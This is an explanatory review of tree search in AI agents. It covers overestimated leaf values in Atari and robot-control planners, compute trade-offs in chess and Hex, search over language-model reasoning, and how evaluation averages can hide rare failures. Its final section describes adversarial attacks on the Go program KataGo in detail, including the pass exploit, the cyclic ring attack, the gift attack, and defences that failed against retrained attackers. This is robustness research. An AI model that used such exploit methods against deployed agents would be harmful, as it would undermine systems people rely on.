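Bad leaf values can ruin a search even when the model is perfect. Hallak, Dalal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Improve Agents without Retraining* (2021) with Rainbow, an agent that chooses Atari moves from learned action values without searching. They added an exhaustive search to agents that already played better than humans. At each move, the program tried every action sequence up to a fixed depth in the game emulator, so the predicted states and rewards were exact. It then scored each leaf with the agent's value function.

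In several games the search lowered the score, sometimes to the level of random play, and the largest drop came from looking just one step ahead. In one Breakout position the ball was falling to the left, and the original agent correctly preferred to move left. But the state one step after moving left had the lowest value, so the search moved right. The low value was reasonable, because the agent was about to lose. The other states looked better only because the agent had rarely visited them in training and its value function overestimated them.

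The search and the agent it was based on chose the same action in only 18% of Breakout states and 1.96% of states in Frostbite, another Atari game. Hallak and colleagues also measured the Bellman error, which is how much an action's estimated value changed when the program looked one step further. This error was 1.5 times smaller for the agent's preferred action than for the others in Breakout, and half as large in Frostbite.

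Their explanation is that unfamiliar states have noisier value estimates, and the maximum of noisier estimates is higher on average. Take a game with four actions and a search depth of three. There are 16 leaves below the agent's preferred first action and 48 below the other three, which are less familiar. Suppose all the leaves are equally good, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.18 too high in the first group and about 0.45 too high in the second. The preferred action would therefore have to be about 0.27 better than the others to look equally good.

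Hallak and colleagues subtract this unfair advantage from every action except the preferred one. For *A* actions and a depth of *h*, the penalty is

γʰ · [ √(ln A) · (δₑ√h − δₒ√(h − 1)) − (δₑ − δₒ)/√8 ],

where δₒ is the Bellman error of the preferred action and δₑ is the average for the others. The program can calculate both during the search. Under the assumptions in the derivation, the preferred action has the higher corrected score on average exactly when it is really better. The main assumptions are that errors are normally distributed and that their spread depends only on whether the first action is the preferred one.

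With the correction, scores rose steadily with depth in all five games they report. Searching four steps ahead more than doubled the original agent's score, and the score in BeamRider rose roughly fivefold. In Asteroids, the uncorrected search did just as well. They also multiplied the penalty by a constant chosen by trying a range of values, so some of the gain may come from tuning.

The problem did not appear when agents trained with the search from the start, because the value function then learned from the states the search reached. After two days of training on the same hardware, agents that searched four steps ahead scored 620 in Breakout and 17,929 in Asteroids, while agents that searched one step ahead scored 385 and 2,093.

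### Sampling trajectories for continuous actions

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) is designed for continuous actions, such as the forces at a robot's joints. It samples whole action sequences and gradually concentrates on the better ones. Like MuZero's, its model works with hidden states and never reconstructs observations, but it is also trained to make each predicted hidden state match the one the encoder produces from the next real observation.

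Chang and colleagues set out the planner's steps and standard settings:

1. Use the policy network to propose 24 sequences of three actions each.
2. Draw another 488 sequences from a normal distribution, centred on the plan from the previous time step.
3. Score all 512 by adding up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state.
4. Keep the best 64 and give each a weight proportional to exp(0.5(V − V_max)), where *V* is its score and V_max is the best score. A sequence that scores 2 below the best gets 37% of the best one's weight.
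5. Move the centre of the distribution to the weighted average of these 64 and set its width to their weighted spread.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until there have been six rounds, each time sampling from the updated distribution. Then pick one of the last 64 with probability proportional to its weight, and carry out its first action.

This makes 3,072 evaluations for every action, and each round searches near the high-scoring plans from the last. If the value function overestimates some unusual state, the search will move towards it. The final plan is also not guaranteed to be the best in the model, because a better one may lie far from anything the planner sampled.

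TD-MPC2 nevertheless outperformed earlier model-based and model-free methods in all four groups of simulated control tasks on which it was tested. Hansen and colleagues used the same settings for all 104 tasks. They also trained a single large version that learned 80 tasks. They warn that giving a learned model unrestricted control of a physical robot could lead to catastrophic failure without additional safety checks.

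Lin and colleagues found that TD-MPC2's value function often greatly overestimated the returns that the policy network achieved. The overestimate was 15% on a one-legged hopper with four action dimensions, 231% on a trotting dog with 36, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61.

One proposed explanation for overestimated values is a mismatch between two policies. The planner chooses the actions that generate the training data, but the value function estimates the return from following the policy network. If the policy network favours an action that the planner never takes, the training data cannot correct that action's estimated value. In a small example, a planner finds a real reward of 10 one step ahead and always goes to it, so it never visits another end state whose estimated value is too high. From a different starting point, its search finds no such reward, and it goes to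 the overrated state. An agent that followed its value estimates directly would have visited that state early and corrected the error.

Lin and colleagues' remedy keeps the policy network close to the actions in the recorded data. It adds fewer than ten lines of code and greatly improves performance on the most complex humanoid tasks.

### Adding search to an agent that did well without it

Chang and colleagues used a chain example to show that random search can fail even with a perfect model and perfect values. In their experiments, they tested whether similar failures occur with learned models and a planner that uses a policy to guide its sampling.

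Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, which learns a very similar model but never plans with it. MR.Q learns to predict states and rewards only to form a useful internal representation, and it acts directly from its policy network. Because the two are built alike, the researchers could add TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and remove it from TD-MPC2. On 17 tasks, they measured the error in the planner's trajectory scores and how much search changed the final return. The table shows five of these tasks. Positive changes mean search helped.

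| Task | MR.Q: score error | MR.Q: change from search | TD-MPC2: score error | TD-MPC2: change from search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, trotting | 3.3 | −207 | 69.3 | +80 |
| Hopper, standing | 3.1 | −28 | 33.9 | +236 |
| Humanoid, standing | 4.0 | −757 | 41.2 | +234 |
| HalfCheetah | 208 | −8,395 | 59.7 | +6,502 |
| Ant | 137 | +166 | 539 | −1,901 |

Search helped TD-MPC2 on 12 of the 17 tasks but MR.Q on only one, although MR.Q predicted the next hidden states more accurately than TD-MPC2 on 13 of the tasks. On Gym, a set of five tasks that includes the last two in the table, adding search cut MR.Q's average score from 1.46 to 0.67. On this scale, random play scores 0 and TD3, an older method without a model, scores 1.

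Search tended to hurt performance on tasks where values were more overestimated. Adding search to MR.Q inflated its value estimates on nearly every task, and search helped only on the task with the least inflation. TD-MPC2's estimates were less inflated overall, but the inflation was high on the tasks where its policy network did better without search. Unlike Lin and colleagues, Chang and colleagues compared the estimates with the planner's own returns, so the value function overestimated even the better of the two policies.

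They conclude that a model's accuracy does not by itself determine whether search will help. One weakness of this argument is that they measured accuracy along the paths trained agents followed. A planner also scores thousands of candidates it rejects, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's model is least accurate on such unlikely sequences. MR.Q's model may therefore be less accurate during planning than the table suggests. The stronger evidence for the role of values is that search began to help after a change that barely affected the model.

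### Taking the lowest of ten values

Chang and colleagues' agent, MRS.Q, adds search to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both as a training target and to score leaves during planning. Smaller changes include normalising the hidden states as in TD-MPC2 and removing random noise from the agent's actions. TD-MPC2 has five value functions, but it trains on the lower estimate from two chosen at random and uses the average of its value functions when it plans.

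In the example with ten unfamiliar routes, suppose the agent has ten independent estimates for each route and uses the lowest. A route that really returns 0.5 then looks better than Route A only if all ten of its estimates exceed 0.6. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten routes is less than one in ten thousand, compared with 97.5% when the agent has a single estimate per route. Using the lowest estimate lowers the value of familiar routes only slightly, because their estimates nearly agree. But it makes the agent too cautious. An unfamiliar route that really returned 0.8 would look better than Route A only 18% of the time.

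Real value functions learn from the same data, so their errors are not independent. If all ten overestimate, the lowest estimate is still too high. Chang and colleagues' results on more than 50 tasks show how well the method works in practice. DMC is the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of the first three tasks in the earlier table, and HumanoidBench is a set of humanoid robot tasks. BMPC is another 2025 extension of TD-MPC2 that trains the policy network to follow the search.

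| Agent | Gym | DMC | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q has the highest average on three of the four benchmarks, but its lead is clear only on the humanoid with hands. On Gym, its confidence interval overlaps with that of MR.Q, which does not search, and on the humanoid without hands it overlaps with TD-MPC2's. On DMC, it still scores slightly below MR.Q. The change therefore recovered most of the performance lost to search, but search brought a large benefit on only some tasks.

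Removing parts of the method shows where the improvement comes from. With two value functions instead of ten, the score fell by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but only by 0.04 on DMC. Twenty were no better overall than ten. Keeping the ten but averaging them when scoring leaves lowered the score by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands, so overestimates harm planning as well as training. The same change to TD-MPC2 raised its averages by only 0.02 to 0.11. It remained far behind MR.Q on Gym, so it must have other weaknesses there.

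The search makes training much slower. A training run on HalfCheetah took 10 hours with MR.Q, 16 hours with ten value functions and no search, and 53 hours with MRS.Q. Chang and colleagues note that their method helps less on tasks with frequent rewards and episodes that never end early, as in DMC. All their tests use simulated continuous control, and MRS.Q looks only three steps ahead.

Taking the lowest value also makes an agent cautious only where its value functions disagree. In the hazard variant, if none of the training data include the loss, all ten functions may give the good continuation a value close to 1. The lowest value would then still be above 0.6, so the agent would take Route B.

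## What extra search buys, measured

Search made many of the control agents worse because their value functions were unreliable. In board games, extra search usually helps, and researchers have measured how much. Computing power can go toward longer search before each move, more search during training, or a larger network. Many published comparisons change two of these at once.

Most of the results are Elo ratings. If one player is rated *d* points above another, its expected score per game (counting a draw as half a win) is

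1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. A rating depends on the pool of opponents, so only ratings from the same study are directly comparable.

### Search at decision time

Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a small AlphaZero-style chess program for 2.5 days on eight graphics cards, at a rental cost of $43. He then tested the finished network with different numbers of simulations per move.

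| Simulations per move | Elo | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Each rating comes from a 100-game match against Stockfish with a fixed search limit. At the two largest budgets, the program evaluated several leaves in parallel. This saves time, but the search chooses leaves before pending results arrive, so the last two gains may be slightly too low.

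Such gains can be compared with those in a toy game where each player draws random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws ten times as many numbers as the opponent wins ten games out of eleven, a lead of exactly 400 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this figure as a baseline for language-model agents, because an agent would gain that much by making ten times as many independent attempts and keeping the best. Braun's program gained more than 400 Elo from its step to 1,000 simulations, but much less from each tenfold increase afterwards. Part of the slowdown may be because strong chess players draw most of their games. In the match at 100,000 simulations, 56 of the 100 games were draws.

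Another chess network, ChessLFM, gains about 310 Elo from its own search, according to *CHSM8* (2026). The search makes each move take 30 times as long. Based on the random-number game, the expected gain from that much extra time would be about 590 Elo.

### Search during training

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick and colleagues separated three uses of search in MuZero: supplying training targets, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions after training. They switched these uses on and off in eight tasks: two Atari games, a simplified Pac-Man, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 9 × 9 Go and three simulated control tasks. They scored each version on a scale where an untrained policy gets 0% and the full MuZero gets 100%.

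| What the agent used search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing beyond one-step lookahead for the targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search remained when the trained agent acted without it. The agent strongly needed search at decision time only in Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum. In a separate test on seven tasks that did not include Go, search after training added 7.4 percentage points. Raising the budget to 625 simulations, from the 10 to 50 used in training, lowered the median score by 4.7 points, perhaps because errors in the learned model compounded.

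Replacing the learned model with the true simulator improved scores little further. The median gain over the ordinary agent was about two points across the tasks. The exception was Ms. Pac-Man, where the score more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the planner information that a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

Searching only two steps ahead during training gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go. Running more simulations per move during training generally produced a better policy, but in many of the tasks, using very large numbers of them made it worse.

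Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested whether search helped them in new ones. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then performance fell sharply. Search with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. Their policy and value networks did not fit the new mazes well enough to guide the search.

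These experiments are from 2020 and cover only MuZero and tasks with little randomness. Braun's program shows how sensitive training can be to where search is reduced. An earlier version searched less in the last part of very long games and left those positions out of the main training data. The network then failed to learn how to finish won games, so more games reached the length limit without a result, about 30% at the worst point. The program used a shallow search's estimate as the training label for these games, which made the network's values even worse. Braun fixed the problem by restoring full searches in the endgame and running one when a game reached the length limit, along with several other changes.

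In another experiment, he trained a program to predict which positions would benefit from a longer search. Using its predictions brought the search results closer to those of a much deeper search with nearly the same amount of computation. But matching a deep search more closely doesn't guarantee better training, since the network trained on these results was 60 to 100 Elo weaker than one trained with an ordinary fixed schedule.

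### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far training can replace search at decision time. He trained about 200 AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, varying network width, network depth and training time, and saved 2,800 versions of the agents during training. All of them used 64-node searches in training, so "training computation" here covers network size and training time but not the depth of the training search. He rated the agents relative to MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of this size, and set MoHex's rating at zero.

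He then varied the search trees of agents for the 9 × 9 board from 1 to 512 nodes. With each tenfold increase in training computation, an agent could reach the same rating using about a fifteenth of the computation at decision time, until its tree was down to one node and could not shrink further.

Whether extra training or extra search takes less computation depends on how often the agent will play. If training takes *T* and all the searches over the agent's lifetime take *S*, the better-trained agent uses 10T + S/15 instead of T + S. The extra training saves computation once *S* exceeds about 9.6T. Extra computation should therefore go into training if the program will make billions of routine decisions, and into search if it will play only a few important games.

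Jones had expected search at decision time to take much less compute than training for the same gain, because a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network over all positions. The measured exchange rate between the two does favour search if an agent makes few decisions, but by less than he had expected.

In the range where more training helped, the best agents gained about 500 Elo for each tenfold increase in training computation. An agent with twice its opponent's computation won about two-thirds of the time. The random-number game gives the same win rate, though Jones says this may be a coincidence. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the minimum computation for perfect play by seven. If this continued beyond 9 × 9, an 11 × 11 board would need 49 times as much computation as a 9 × 9 board.

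### Chess networks that do not search

Networks can now play strong chess without searching a tree. For *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each. Producing the resulting 15.3 billion values would have taken a single processor over 24 years. They then trained transformers, the type of network used in language models, to predict these values. The network scores each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest score.

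The ratings below come from a tournament among all the players. "Value network" means the program evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the move with the best evaluation.

| Player | Elo without tree search | Elo with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | |
| Transformer, 136 million | 2,259 | |
| Transformer, 270 million | 2,299 | |
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy), 1,992 (value network) | 2,470 |
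| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy), 2,418 (value network) | 2,858 |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | | 2,711 |

With 400 simulations, search added 478 Elo to AlphaZero's value network and 440 Elo to that of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method. Increasing the transformer's size thirtyfold added 274 Elo. The largest transformer was still 412 Elo below the searching program whose evaluations it had learned to predict, and Ruoss and colleagues were unsure whether a larger network would close the gap.

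Against human players in fast online games, the largest transformer reached a rating of 2,895, which is grandmaster level, but it scored only 2,299 against other programs. It also had some help from search in these games. When it rated all of its top five moves at least 99% likely to win, it could not distinguish between them and sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or lost, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose the move in such positions. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) write in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that nobody has tested any of these networks in games at classical time limits, which would be needed to settle a claim about grandmaster strength.

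By 2026, better network design had produced larger gains than Ruoss and colleagues got from making networks larger. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares are related by the way pieces move. It rated 2,374 when choosing moves in a single evaluation. An older convolutional network of nearly the same size rated 2,096, and Ruoss and colleagues' largest network rated 2,299 while using 56 times as much computation per move. When Monroe and colleagues put the two similar-sized networks into the full Leela engine, the new one was still over 100 Elo stronger, so search had corrected only some of the older network's mistakes.

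It is hard to make up for a weak network by searching longer. Braun trained a student network on his main program's stored games and searches, with 13.4 times fewer parameters than the main network. With 100,000 simulations per move, the student rated 2,873, about the same as the main network with 1,000. In *CHSM8*'s tests, the 9-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues rated 2,403 at 8 milliseconds per move. ChessLFM has 25 times as many parameters and took 759 milliseconds per move with search, but rated only 2,001. The 136-million-parameter transformer also rated higher than the 270-million one in those tests, so a larger network isn't always stronger.

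In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a learned policy for Hex on a 13 × 13 board scored between 81.1% and 99.6% with search against the same policy without search. But a policy based on heuristic rules beat the learned one in every game, both when neither used search and when both did.

The description "without search" applies only to how these networks choose moves after training. Ruoss and colleagues used labels from Stockfish's searches, and Monroe and colleagues took theirs from games in which Leela searched 600 nodes per move. Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the Chessformer network without further search by having it play itself and learn from its own value estimates. After about two thousand training steps, its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, and its playing strength stayed the same or rose slightly.

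### Trees made of text

Tree search with a language model requires defining the states and actions and how to score them. *Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (2023) describes an early method, Reasoning via Planning (RAP). In Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks in a required order, the state is a description of where the blocks are, and an action is an instruction such as "pick up the red block". The language model generates several possible actions, then serves as the world model by describing the state each action would lead to. MCTS explores the resulting tree.

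As *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, RAP scores a step by combining two numbers:

r = r₁^α · r₂^(1−α).

Here r₁ is how likely the model considers the action, r₂ is how well the predicted state fits the goal, and α sets their relative weight. With α = 0.5, a step with r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.4 scores 0.6. The language model supplies the proposals, the predictions and the scores, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. If the model wrongly believes a block is free to move, it may propose the move, predict success and give the step a high score, and a longer search would not reveal the mistake.

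In a mathematics problem, the state can be the problem and the solution written so far. An action adds a piece of text, which may be a whole step or a single token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the old text plus the new piece, so the world model is exact. The only difficulty is in scoring the leaves, which requires estimating whether a half-finished solution will lead to a correct answer.

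### DeepSeek's failed attempt

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model of that name, describes an abandoned attempt to build an AlphaZero-style loop for reasoning. The developers divided answers into smaller parts, searched for good answers with MCTS guided by a value model, trained both the language model and the value model on the results, and then repeated the process.

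They gave two main reasons for the failure. First, text has a vastly larger search space than chess, and when they limited how far each node could be extended, the search tended to settle on mediocre solutions. Second, the value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes directly affect the generated text. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a value model fine-grained enough for this was hard to train, and without one the language model could not keep improving through its own searches.

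The failure was in using search during training. DeepSeek's developers still thought MCTS could improve answers at decision time if a good value model already existed. They called their experiments early and gave no figures, so readers can't tell from their account how close the method came to working.

DeepSeek-R1 performed about as well on reasoning tasks as o1, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, without using tree search. It learned by writing complete answers and receiving a reward when the final answer passed a simple rule-based check.

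### Where tree search over text has worked

rStar-Math, a system from the same month, used MCTS and reported success. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes how it works. A small language model writes each step of a solution both as an explanation and as Python code, and the program runs the code to check the step. The verified solutions then serve as training data for the language model and for a second model that judges steps. After four rounds, starting from 747,000 problems, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 90.0% of the problems in MATH, a standard test set. It also solved 53.3% of the problems in an American olympiad qualifying exam, which is 8 out of 15. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27% to 79%.

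DeepMind's AlphaProof, published in *Nature* in 2025, writes formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The state is the list of statements that still need proof, and an action is a command that simplifies or splits one of them. A network proposes commands and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero decides which commands to pursue. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after human experts had translated them into Lean. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and together the two systems reached the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof also trained for days on variations of the problems it solved, so the result does not isolate the contribution of the tree search.

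The branching factor explains part of the difference from DeepSeek's experience. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible sequences of ten tokens, compared with about 5 × 10¹⁵ sequences of ten moves in chess. Most of the token sequences are nonsense that a good policy would never propose, but many sensible ones remain. Searching over larger units, such as a step with its code or a line of a proof, makes the tree much shallower, and the program can sample a handful of candidates at each node.

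The leaf score also matters. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), rStar-Math guides its search with a model trained on preferences to judge which of two steps is better, which is easier than learning a precise value for each step. LLaMA-Berry, which also combines MCTS with a language model, compares solutions in pairs and builds an overall ranking from the comparisons.

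An exact checker gives the search reliable information that doesn't depend on any network. DeepSeek's checker worked only on final answers, so the search could not use it to find errors in partial solutions. Lean rejects an invalid step immediately, and it will not accept a false proof even if AlphaProof's value estimates are wrong. rStar-Math's check is weaker, because code can run without errors and still answer the wrong question. No experiment has changed the branching factor, the leaf score and the checker one at a time, so this explanation is an inference from systems that also differ in other ways.

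Exact checkers are rare outside mathematics and programming. *From System 1 to System 2* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, notes that MCTS needs many simulations and depends heavily on how the designer defines actions and rewards, and that definitions that work well in one field may not suit another. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts MCTS back into training on problems with checkable answers. It compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the most promising one, instead of walking down from the root each time.

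### Search in leading systems

The strongest chess programs still use search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish, which uses alpha-beta search, and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, which uses MCTS. Leela, using the Chessformer network, has also beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments.

It is not publicly known whether the leading commercial language models use tree search, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish full descriptions of how their models produce a response. A model that writes one long chain of reasoning, one that writes many answers and picks the best, and one that searches a tree would all look similar to a user, who waits longer and gets a better answer. Surveys such as *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describe research systems with published methods, such as RAP, and can't show what the commercial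 developers use. Long reasoning is therefore not evidence of tree search, and a safety argument that relies on tree search would need the developer to confirm that the model uses it.

### What an average can hide

All these measurements are averages over games, tasks or problems, and a rare disaster barely changes an average. Suppose Braun's program at 100,000 simulations had a flaw that turned one win in every hundred games into a loss. Its rating would fall by about 7 points, too small a drop to detect in its match, where the 95% confidence interval is 91 points wide.

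In the hazard variant of the two-route problem, a policy that always takes Route B and goes left and then right has a 37% chance of avoiding the loss in 100 tests. It would then score a perfect 1 and rank above a policy that takes the safe Route A, which would score 0.6.

A network can even improve on one average while getting worse elsewhere. Miłosz and colleagues trained one version of their network only on chess puzzles. It gained more puzzle accuracy than any other version they tested but lost about 260 Elo in actual play. Another version, trained by self-play without a constraint keeping it close to the original network, got better at finding short forced checkmates, but its probability of producing the whole solution for checkmates in five moves fell to 7% of the original network's.

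Larger tests put a tighter limit on an agent's failure rate. If an agent completes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. That gives 3% for 100 games and 0.3% for the 1,024 games that Jones played between each pair of agents. Showing that an agent fails less than once in a million decisions would take about three million tests without a failure. The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the agent will face, which is false if an opponent looks for positions that the agent misjudges.

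## Positions that strong Go programs misjudge

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, can perform very differently depending on who chooses the test positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to find KataGo's mistakes. The opponent loses to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo using enough search to play at a superhuman level.

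### Training an opponent to find mistakes

KataGo learned by playing against itself, as AlphaZero did, and its training used about 57 million games. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human with more than about 128 simulations per move. In self-play, each version faces an opponent that could exploit its weaknesses, so one might expect training to remove them. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

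The attacking program could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. KataGo stayed fixed and did not learn from its losses.

The attacker trained much like AlphaZero, but it played against KataGo instead of itself and learned only from its own moves. On KataGo's turns, its search sampled a move from KataGo's policy network, whereas an ordinary search would have looked for the reply that the attacker's own network rated best. The attacker therefore learned what works against KataGo, which may not work against other opponents. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win, ending with the strongest network running 131,072 simulations per move.

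A Go game ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack exploited this rule. The attacker got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points, and won 99.9% of games when KataGo did not search. After KataGo's last move in these games, its value network always put its chance of winning above 99.5%, but it won only 1.2% of them. When KataGo searched with just eight simulations per move, the attacker's win rate fell to 15%. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

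Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass until passing was harmless. This stopped the attack completely but created another weakness. A further attacker learned to set up positions where KataGo should pass because every other move loses stones. A separate training run against the patched program found a much more serious weakness.

### The cyclic attack

Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. The new attacker wins by capturing one very large group that forms a ring.

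The attacker first places a few stones in one part of the board, where they appear to be lost. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly surrounds the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves in one game that the researchers analysed. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189 of that game with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the group. In such games, KataGo's value network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the capture, and often until one move before.

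The attacker used 600 simulations per move in all of these games, and the attack also worked with the passing patch removed:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy network only) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games, the 95% confidence interval for the last figure is about 58% to 84%. Training this attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, though a version trained with about half that amount already won 94% of games at 4,096 simulations.

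### Why the search misses the danger

The value network seems to respond to the ring itself. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions in which changing one or two stones completed or broke a ring without changing the best move or which groups could survive. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest internal differences were in two or three of the 256 channels of one late layer. David Wu, KataGo's developer, hypothesizes that information passes around the ring without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly and rates the group as very safe.

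Search could in principle correct the mistake, because it has a perfect model of the game and the capture is visible once it happens. But every leaf before the capture receives nearly the same inflated value, and averaging does not help because the errors all have the same sign. A move that saves the ring therefore looks no better than a move elsewhere. The opponent's attacking moves look pointless, so PUCT gives them few simulations.

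Suppose the attacker needs three more moves to capture the ring, and the search tries each of them in 5% of the simulations that reach that turn. If KataGo's replies do not interfere, one simulation in 8,000 reaches the capture, or one in 160,000 if the attacker needs four moves. The search concentrates on this line once a simulation reaches the capture, but that may happen too late. The chess traps that defeat UCT work similarly, although the misleading evaluations come from random rollouts rather than a trained network.

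The win rates alone don't prove that search improves KataGo's judgment, because the attacker's predictions also get worse as KataGo searches more. The attacker assumes that KataGo plays straight from its policy network. To test KataGo's judgment separately, Wang and colleagues took ten positions from lost games in which KataGo, using 1,600 simulations, had missed its last chance to win. When they searched these positions for longer, KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten at 5,000 simulations, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

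In another six positions, the capture was only three moves away. KataGo found a winning move in five of them with 500,000 simulations but needed more than a million in the sixth. With 200 legal moves per turn, there are about 8 million sequences of three moves, so in that position the learned guidance saved little compared with trying them all.

The attacker also adapted to longer searches. In games it won against KataGo at the lower search budget, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. At 10 million simulations, the average was 8.4. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million simulations per move and reran the search with a billion. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. Because the positions came only from lost games, this test does not measure how often a billion simulations would fail, but it does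 show that a practical increase in search cannot be relied on to reveal the danger.

### Other programs and a human attacker

The attacker also won some games against programs it had never trained against, even though its search modeled the opponent as KataGo. It beat Leela Zero in 8 of 132 games and ELF OpenGo in 5 of 142. Both programs were using enough search that even the best human players would almost never beat them.

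Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the highest-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, enough for a professional to beat any opponent. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the flaw does not depend on one program's weights or an exact sequence of moves.

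### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions based on the cyclic attack. By May 2023, the original attacker won 5.9% of games against KataGo without search, and none of 400 games when KataGo used 1,600 simulations. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the updated networks, it used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 simulations.

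Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, continued this contest, tried two other defences, and trained new attackers against each defended program. All four results below are for programs using 65,536 simulations per move. The last column gives the attacker's total training computation as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training computation |
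|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer-based program | 78% | 467% |

The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to the "gift attack", which does not involve rings (*Beyond the Board*, 2024). KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as if it could then take one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the extra move to rescue a group that had seemed lost. KataGo's network receives an input marking such forbidden moves, yet the attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations. More search made the attack much less effective.

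Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift attack won none of 200 games at 512 simulations, and the cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 simulations had fallen from 65% to 3%. Another cyclic attacker, which makes a larger ring, then won 75% of games at 4,096 simulations.

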